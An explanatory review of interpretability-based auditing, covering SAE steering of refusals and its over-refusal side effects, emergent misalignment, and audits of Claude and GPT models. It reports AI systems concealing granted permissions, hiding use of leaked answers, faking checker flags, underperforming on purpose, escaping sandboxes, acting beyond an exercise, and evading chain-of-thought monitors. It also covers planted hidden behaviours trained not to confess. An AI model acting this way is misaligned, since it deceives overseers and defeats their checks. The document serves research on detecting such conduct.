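O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and found that fewer than 100 SAE latents were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates from this set to a high value and kept latent 22373, which increased refusals most reliably.

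| | No steering | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

The refusal rates come from one benchmark, WildGuard, which includes disguised requests. Clamping also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks spread over several turns. But a system prompt worked slightly better against those jailbreaks and had almost no effect on knowledge or mathematics.

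Some extra refusals of harmless requests are unsurprising, but refusals don't explain the lost accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues found none in the benchmark answers, so the steered model was getting the questions wrong. On MMLU, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, it chose C much more often than any other answer.

They then amplified a latent for Western philosophy to see whether the damage was specific to refusal. Accuracy fell even further in some tests, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered accuracy, from 79 to 61 per cent in mathematics. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying a latent strongly, whatever its subject. Yang and colleagues cite findings that steering can change a model's refusals and its susceptibility to jailbreaks, so even directions that look harmless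 can weaken refusals.

Assogba and colleagues, whose vectors balanced safety and usefulness better, chose their latents differently. They compared latent values on the tokens of a harmful request when it appeared alone and when it appeared inside a jailbreak. They selected the latents that changed consistently and added back the average difference. For example, if the jailbreak lowers a latent for dangerous requests from 3 to 1 on those tokens, steering adds 2. They call the method context-conditioned, but the context affects only how they build the vector, and they use the same vector on harmless prompts.

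They tested it on four models, including types of jailbreak they had not used to choose the latents. It preserved knowledge, instruction following and fluency better than a difference of means did in 11 of 12 comparisons. Knowledge scores barely changed even when resistance to jailbreaks rose considerably. Instruction following fell steadily as resistance increased, perhaps because many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions.

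Good results often required steering tens or hundreds of latents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues pushed one latent to a high value in an early layer. This difference may explain the smaller side effects, but the studies also used different models and SAEs, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing them. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which would avoid most of the side effects on ordinary requests.

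### Predicting side effects

Testing thousands of latents on full benchmarks is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which ones will steer cleanly. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, starts from an approximation for small changes. If g is the gradient of a later latent's value with respect to h, and d is the dictionary direction we add, then

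change in the later latent ≈ α(g·d)

This extends the earlier formula for overlapping directions to include how the layers in between transform the change. Steering along a direction that overlaps with many of these gradients should disturb many later latents.

Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models. For each latent, Duan measured whether it changed the next-token scores in a similar way in different contexts, and how many later latents it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on those scores. Duan then tried to predict both results from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close the latent's direction is to others in the dictionary, which latents are active together, and which output tokens the direction favours.

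These properties predicted side effects better than the latent's frequency or typical strength alone. Crowded directions were the best predictor of side effects in GPT-2 small, while the effect on output tokens best predicted disturbed latents in Pythia-70M. When Duan used the predictions to select latents for new contexts, the selected latents were better on both measures in GPT-2. They were more consistent in Pythia and disturbed fewer later latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The benefit in Gemma 2 2B was only partial.

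A researcher would therefore have to refit the predictions for each model and SAE. Duan also measured immediate effects at α = 1, so the results don't show whether the method could predict the loss of mathematical ability that O'Brien and colleagues found with much stronger steering.

### When a model recovers in mid-answer

Sometimes a model starts to follow a steering vector and then returns to the original task. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a latent for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to optics.

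The researchers counted an answer as a recovery if the model openly started again and its last attempt was better than its first. This happened in 3.8 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's steered answers and in less than 1 per cent of those from each of the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The steering had to be moderate, because strong steering produced repetitive text from which the model rarely recovered.

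To find latents involved in this behaviour, the researchers compared normal answers with answers they had attached to the wrong questions, and identified 26. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while ablating similar random latents did not lower it. The 26 latents therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them.

Reading the off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, so the model need not be detecting the interference in its own activations. In a control experiment, the researchers copied the beginning of a steered answer into a run without steering, and the model still restarted. Steering also makes recovery harder. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model, and about 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half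 of the steered model's.

It is less clear why relevance improves after the restart. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after a normal on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. The correction may be more useful context than an ordinary passage, or it may activate something in the model that counteracts the steering vector.

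An instruction to stop and get back on track if the answer wandered raised the recovery rate to 14.8 per cent. Such recovery could help a model resist tampering with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that a developer applies for safety. McKenzie and colleagues did not test safety-related directions such as honesty, and they counted only recoveries that the model announced. An auditor who steers a model should therefore check that the effect lasts through the whole answer.

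## How audits of frontier models use these tools

Steering can help an auditor find out whether a direction affects a behaviour, though it is too unreliable to be a routine correction. In audits of frontier models, researchers first read activation vectors for clues to the cause of a problem, then test those clues by steering or another method. Anthropic traced strange replies to faulty training data this way, and OpenAI found a latent that can make GPT-4o malicious. Anthropic also publishes figures for how often its models internally treat an audit as a test, which are harder to interpret.

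### From a strange reply to its cause

A full white-box audit has five steps:

1. Find two things to compare, such as transcripts with and without the strange behaviour, or checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after a stage of training.
2. List the latents or directions that differ most between them, or read descriptions of the activation vectors.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
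4. Steer along the suspected direction, or ablate it, and see whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.
5. Look for confirmation from a different kind of evidence, such as the training data.

When early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The most useful evidence, however, came from changing a prompt and searching the training data. The word "vodka" in one prompt was probably not the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne".

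The researchers then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. The model represented the new language long before it wrote any of it. This led the researchers to malformed training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. Training on such pairs rewards a model for guessing a user's "real" language from small cues.

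The malformed training examples are better confirmation than another reading of the residual stream would have been, because anyone with access to the data can check them and the developer can repair them. Retraining the model without them would be the decisive test.

### A model with a planted flaw

In a real audit, nobody knows in advance what flaws the model has, so researchers also test their methods on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are the systems that rate a model's replies during training. The flaw produced dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions.

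Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. The successful techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The results therefore show that deeper access helped, but not how much SAEs contributed.

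Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, to auditing agents, which are language models that run a whole investigation by themselves. According to a summary by Noqta, agents with an NLA identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. Earlier agents had needed the training data that caused the flaw, but agents with an NLA could succeed without it.

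A success rate of 15 per cent is low for one investigation, but agents are cheap to run again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be between 72 and 80 per cent. In practice it would be lower, because agents using the same tools on the same model tend to miss the same things. The auditor would also have eight or nine wrong answers to rule out. This flaw was fairly easy to notice because it showed up in dozens of behaviours. A flaw that appears only after a rare trigger would give an agent much less evidence.

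### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Training a language model to do one narrow thing badly can make it malicious in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code, and named it emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, showed that training on bad advice can cause it too. The researchers generated 6,000 requests for each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect replies. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

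They then used an SAE to look for what had changed inside the model, a procedure they call model diffing:

1. Run the original and the retrained model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the malicious behaviour, and calculate how much each latent's average value rose.
2. Rank all 2.1 million latents by this increase and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, and select the latents that make it most malicious while no more than 10 per cent of its answers are incoherent.
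4. Subtract the selected latents' directions in the retrained models, to see whether the malicious answers become rarer.
5. Read the texts on which those latents are most active.

Ten latents remained. The one with the strongest effect on the behaviour, which the researchers labelled "toxic persona", ranked tenth by how much it had risen. Choosing the latent that had risen most would therefore have picked the wrong one.

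Testing both adding and subtracting the vector also makes the result more convincing, because adding a vector can change behavior even along a direction the model never normally uses. If subtracting the vector makes a misaligned model behave better, that is evidence that the model was relying on that direction, although ablation would be stronger evidence.

When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad answers, the model sometimes took on another character in its chain of thought, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". This gives some support, independent of the SAE, to the idea that bad training data activates a character the model already represents. But the researchers did their steering on GPT-4o, so the o3-mini result doesn't confirm what the latent does in that model.

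The toxic persona latent also worked as a detector. It was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined, and its activation sometimes rose before their ordinary tests found any misalignment. They propose using such latents as an early warning during training. After the insecure-code training, further training on 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely without steering.

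This kind of early warning covers only the type of misalignment that produced it. When the researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona might miss that change.

Another weakness of the ranking is that it includes changes caused by the subject of the training data. Training a model on health advice makes its health latents more active, whether the advice is good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) removes these changes by subtracting the effect of training on good advice about the same subject. For example, a medicine latent that rises by 3 after both bad and good advice has a difference of 0, while a mockery latent that rises by 2 after bad advice and stays the same after good advice has a difference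 of 2 and moves up the list.

The study's researchers keep the 200 latents that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each subject. They then choose among these by description, preferring rising latents about jailbreaks, toxicity or sarcasm and falling ones about refusal or empathy. This saves a lot of steering, but it favours latents that match what the researchers expected to find. OpenAI's researchers steered first and read the descriptions afterwards, so a latent with a harmless-sounding description could still be selected.

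### Cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, Anthropic's checks on new models included white-box analysis. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in April, has a section on it. *Section 4b*, from a third-party guide to the card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and measured SAE latents for reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same guide, explains that the system flagged transcripts using a 99th-percentile threshold.

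A percentile threshold finds the transcripts that stand out most from the rest, whether or not they show bad behaviour. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the same set of transcripts, about 1 per cent will exceed it for each latent, even when the model has done nothing wrong. The threshold is therefore useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but it is a poor measure of how often the model deceives anyone.

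Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how an early version of the model added code to a file to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the evidence and described this as harmless tidying. When researchers examined this behaviour, they found that latents for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. An activation verbalizer, which turns an activation vector into text much as an NLA does, produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step.

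In another test, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database that it was not supposed to read. It didn't admit this, and gave a narrow but not suspiciously narrow range of values. The verbalizer's text referred to cheating with plausible deniability, and to the risk that an exact answer would look suspicious.

A careful reader of the first transcript could have found the extra permission without any white-box tools. The tools' readings are evidence about whether the model represented the clean-up as concealment or as tidying. The two tools support each other only partly, because both read the same activations and the verbalizer, like an NLA, may have guessed the motive from the context. The SAE latents are less prone to this problem.

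A third case involved the tools for reading emotions. A user asked the model to rewrite some code, which required deleting files, but forgot to provide a tool for deletion. The model emptied the files instead. Transformer reports that a representation of guilt and shame was active, but the model still went ahead. In steering tests, vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for unpleasant ones made them rarer. Guilt may therefore normally make the model less likely to take such actions, but the tests measured an average effect, so they can't establish what the representation did in this transcript.

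Transformer adds that these incidents were very rare and seem to have occurred only in earlier versions. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. In the June 2026 system card for the next generation, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that it internally represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

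### Does the model treat the audit as a test?

A model might behave well in an audit because it represents the situation as a test. Auditors can count how often it writes that it is being tested, but the count also depends on style. Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more such comments than Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the third-party guide, explains that this was mostly because Mythos Preview refused more often and phrased its refusals differently.

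White-box tools can look for a model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested. Noqta reports that the NLA detected this suspicion in Opus 4.6 in about 16 per cent of transcripts from a test involving destructive code and 26 per cent from a coding benchmark. Anthropic found it in less than 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data.

Nobody can check these readings directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed as expected. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, the NLA's readings showed less evaluation awareness. This is reassuring, but the readings would also have shown less if the verbalizer's output had reflected its own estimate of how artificial the text looked.

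Researchers can use steering to test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed directions for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it worked through audit scenarios, and measured how often it misbehaved. They also steered with random vectors as a control. Suppressing some of the evaluation-awareness directions made misbehaviour more common, which suggests that the model had been behaving better partly because it represented the scenario as a test.

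Steering with random vectors helps researchers estimate how much of a change comes from steering in general. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of scenarios without steering, 3 per cent with random vectors and 7 per cent when researchers suppress evaluation awareness. The total rise is 5 percentage points, but only 4 are specific to the suppressed directions. Even those 4 could have another cause, because a direction for "this situation looks staged" may overlap with one for "something is wrong here", and a model without the second might behave worse on a real task too.

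### Mythos 5.2 and its 43 per cent

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both express suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and lists interpretability among its other sources of evidence.

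The system card also measures internal evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. These are the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or higher:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

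The figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which argues that it is unclear what they measure. A score of 6 requires readings that connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. If the model clearly represented the test but acted no differently, the transcript would score 5 at most. The share of transcripts with any internal awareness could therefore be well above 43 per cent.

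The 43 per cent figure also cannot be compared directly with the one for Mythos Preview. In about 29 per cent of that model's transcripts, *Evaluation Awareness* reports internal signs that the model was considering the possibility of a test, whether or not this affected its choices. The 43 per cent figure comes from a different model and uses a stricter definition.

cheema's more serious objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. On the scale's definition, a model could score 6 because it refused a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or because it took a risk it would have avoided with a real user. The first would make an audit too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. A judge's opinion that awareness and a choice are connected is also weaker evidence than an intervention. Repeating the Sonnet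 4.5 experiment on these transcripts, with random vectors as a control, would give an estimate of both the direction and the size.

Some second-hand evidence about the direction comes from an earlier model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarizes the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding tasks where cheating the grader was a particular risk, and describes 6 per cent as actively exploitative. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by adding hedges, but not the code.

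The effect matters for other results in the same card. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running code), and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This is a large improvement, but some of it could come from models staying inside the sandbox because they represent it as a test.

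Incidents, as well as readings of model internals, have changed Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. In September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about what its models had done in cybersecurity evaluations. It also rated the risk "low" for Mythos 5.2, and thezvi tentatively agrees with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

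### Who has access to the activations

Anthropic and OpenAI carried out nearly all these investigations on their own models. They don't publish the weights of Claude or of GPT-4o and its successors, so nobody else can read the activations without permission. The audits also relied on internal training data, checkpoints and transcripts. Without the training data, an outside researcher could have suspected that Opus 4.6 was guessing users' first languages but couldn't have found the malformed examples.

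Outsiders can study open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several ready-made NLAs for that purpose. Other researchers can use these to test the methods, but not to check a particular claim about Claude.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that partly opened its models to outside assessment by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, these organisations can use checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

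Goodfire's part is the closest to the work described here. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that they will have access to internal signals from the training runs. By contrast, the access OpenAI has described for METR's study of its largest reinforcement learning run consists of sampling from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records.

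It is doubtful that this amounts to an independent audit. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings as the work proceeds. The blogger thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Apollo's publication terms are clearer. It will write two public reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not ask it to remove a conclusion simply because it is unfavourable.

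thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements cover short pilots with limits on whom the assessors may talk to, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticized the terms, arguing that they make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide.

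Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it might examine. IT之家, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025 and that OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers turned down the sale because they expected the company to be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

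## What activations show that outputs do not, and the reverse

Auditors of a frontier model can examine its outputs and actions, its written chain of thought, and its activations. Claude Opus 4.6's activations have contained signs of suspicion the model never put into words. But when researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and compared ways of finding them, the best prompting methods beat every method that used activations.

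| | Outputs and actions | Chain of thought | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | what the model wrote and did | the reasoning it wrote first | what it had computed at one token and layer |
| Who can obtain it | anyone who can use the model | the developer and outsiders it admits; anyone, for open models | the same |
| Cost | running the model and judging the text | the same, with more text | almost nothing for a probe, hundreds of generated tokens per vector for an NLA |
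| Typical miss | a flaw that the tests don't trigger | a reason the model didn't write | a property the tool has no label for, or a token nobody read |
| Typical false alarm | an honest mistake that looks deliberate | a suspicion that had no effect on the answer | a correlate of the property, or an invented detail |

### The same answer for different reasons

When an engineer plans to shut a model down, the model may refuse to blackmail the engineer either because it represents blackmail as harmful or because the scenario looks like a test. Its reply could be identical in both cases. An auditor who sees only outputs could vary the scenario and check whether the reply changes, but would have to guess which details made the scenario look like a test.

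Activations can also make a model look less suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which auditors rigged Opus 4.6's calculation tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It could have been hiding the tool's result or relying on its own calculation. The NLA descriptions supported the second explanation, because they showed the model reaching 491 before it called the tool. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had represented the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. An attribution graph, which traces influence between SAE latents, also showed that the earlier 491 had more influence on the answer than the tool's 492.

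In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written reasoning didn't mention a checker, but the NLA described the line as a way to mislead one. As with the model's other cover-ups, the text showed the misconduct, and the activations added evidence only about the motive.

### Sixteen evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6

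In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared written and unwritten evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation vector at each one. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Its judgements matched those of two researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. A separate judge checked the text itself for suspicion of being tested.

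The NLA showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. It did so in more than 5 per cent of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

The researchers chose 5 per cent because the NLA had flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of internal coding work, or 4 per cent, which they took as the noise level. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate of such flags could be from below 1 per cent to about 14 per cent, so a result just above 5 per cent is weak evidence. The 26 per cent on a coding benchmark, mentioned in the previous section, is much harder to explain as noise.

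The percentages are also hard to interpret because a transcript is counted if any one of 50 tokens shows awareness. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, and these mistakes were independent, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged even if none contained awareness. If real awareness appeared at only 1 per cent of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss it 61 per cent of the time.

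Sampling may partly explain an odd result on the blackmail evaluation, where the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's written responses did. The written suspicion took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of tokens could miss it. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the written suspicion. This was the only evaluation where the descriptions could often be checked against the text, and they missed much of the suspicion written there.

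The researchers also steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations. The NLA's readings rose and fell as expected on all six, even where the model wrote nothing about a test. The NLA can therefore detect that direction when someone adds it to the residual stream, but its readings without steering may still have been wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to compare evaluations, because a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 per cent of the time.

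An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers accept that this might also work, but the model could then notice clues it had missed while answering, or reply dishonestly.

### A chain of thought that helps less

Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a November study in which OpenAI checked six models for such statements. Depending on the model, they appeared in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A written suspicion is therefore informative, but it can also appear when nobody is testing the model.

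Researchers can edit a chain of thought to test its influence, much as they steer activations. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with reasoning models in 2025. Removing mentions of a test from the reasoning made covert actions more common, and adding such mentions made them rarer. In another transcript, a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of those to wrong ones. Researchers could tell from the chain of thought, without reading activations, that the model knew the correct answers.

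But models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced their answers. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. Leaving out the hint doesn't always make the reasoning false, though. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

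Newer models may be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that it shows more signs of evaluation awareness. thezvi expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular escape or sabotage attempts. The card's finding covers only some tests, so it is narrower than thezvi's forecast.

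The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that showing a monitor another model's reasoning can make the monitor less accurate. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag transcripts in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have contained plausible explanations that led the monitor to clear transcripts it would otherwise have flagged, but OpenAI's card gives neither a cause nor the number of transcripts. AISI also had little choice of monitor, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. Other experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. The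 51 per cent miss rate from this one set-up therefore can't be taken as a general rate.

Anthropic's evidence is less direct. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes a test in which models had to continue work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When it did so, its outputs were much more likely to conflict with its written reasoning. thezvi reports that, according to the Mythos 5.2 system card, the model's covert capabilities were stronger than before but, in Anthropic's view, too weak to undermine its argument that the risk is low. That finding is about what the model can hide and doesn't measure how often its reasoning is misleading in practice. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list as limitations that covert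 capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

### Why outputs still come first

Activations don't harm anyone until they lead to an action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Those actions were enough to show that something had gone wrong, whatever the activations contained. An auditor who had found only worrying latents would still have had to show that they affected what the model did.

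People can also read text directly, without decoding it first. The Decoder reports that an NLA's claims about general topics are right about 64 per cent of the time, but its specific quotes or numbers are right only 24 per cent of the time. Readers can misread a transcript too, but it is an exact record of what the model wrote.

Tests of outputs are also easy to repeat on another model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box audits don't depend on a system's inner workings. Anthropic could compare several Claude models on the same set of over 1,800 sandbox scenarios. Help Net Security reports rates of 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 5.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, alongside those for the Mythos models. An SAE or NLA normally has to be trained for each model, so differences between two models' readings may come from the tools rather than the models.

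Outputs show how a model behaves only for the inputs and setting that were tested. A model that represents a sandbox as a test may act differently outside it.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, either through supervised fine-tuning on replies that did not reveal the behaviour or through KTO, a stricter method that also penalised earlier confessions. They used all four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced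 56 models.

An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The agent ran 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

The most successful tools were three unusual ways of prompting. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion gives it raw text without the chat format. A helper model generated many varied prompts for each method and returned all the results to the agent.

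| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were two kinds of steering vector, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and supervised fine-tuning, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the KTO models. Activation oracles and steering towards confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

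Reading the activations clearly helped in some audits. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and an auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With an SAE, the agent noticed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 attempts. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and 15 by prefilling with a helper.

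User sampling helped the agent investigate the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, but no white-box tool did. In user sampling, the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered this behaviour.

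### A good clue and a bad audit

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion as a tool, the agent never tried it. A helper model solved this by generating the prompts automatically, which suggests white-box tools might also do better with more support. However, the researchers had already put considerable work into filtering the SAE and oracle outputs, because the raw versions were too long and noisy for the agent to use.

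Noisy tools also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to flaws they didn't have, and the agent spent its limited budget investigating these. The problem also arose with Petri, an automated black-box auditor. Agents given its transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and did slightly worse overall.

Finally, agents failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The SAE gave a good clue, latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have understood the clue, so the auditor's limitations may partly explain the result.

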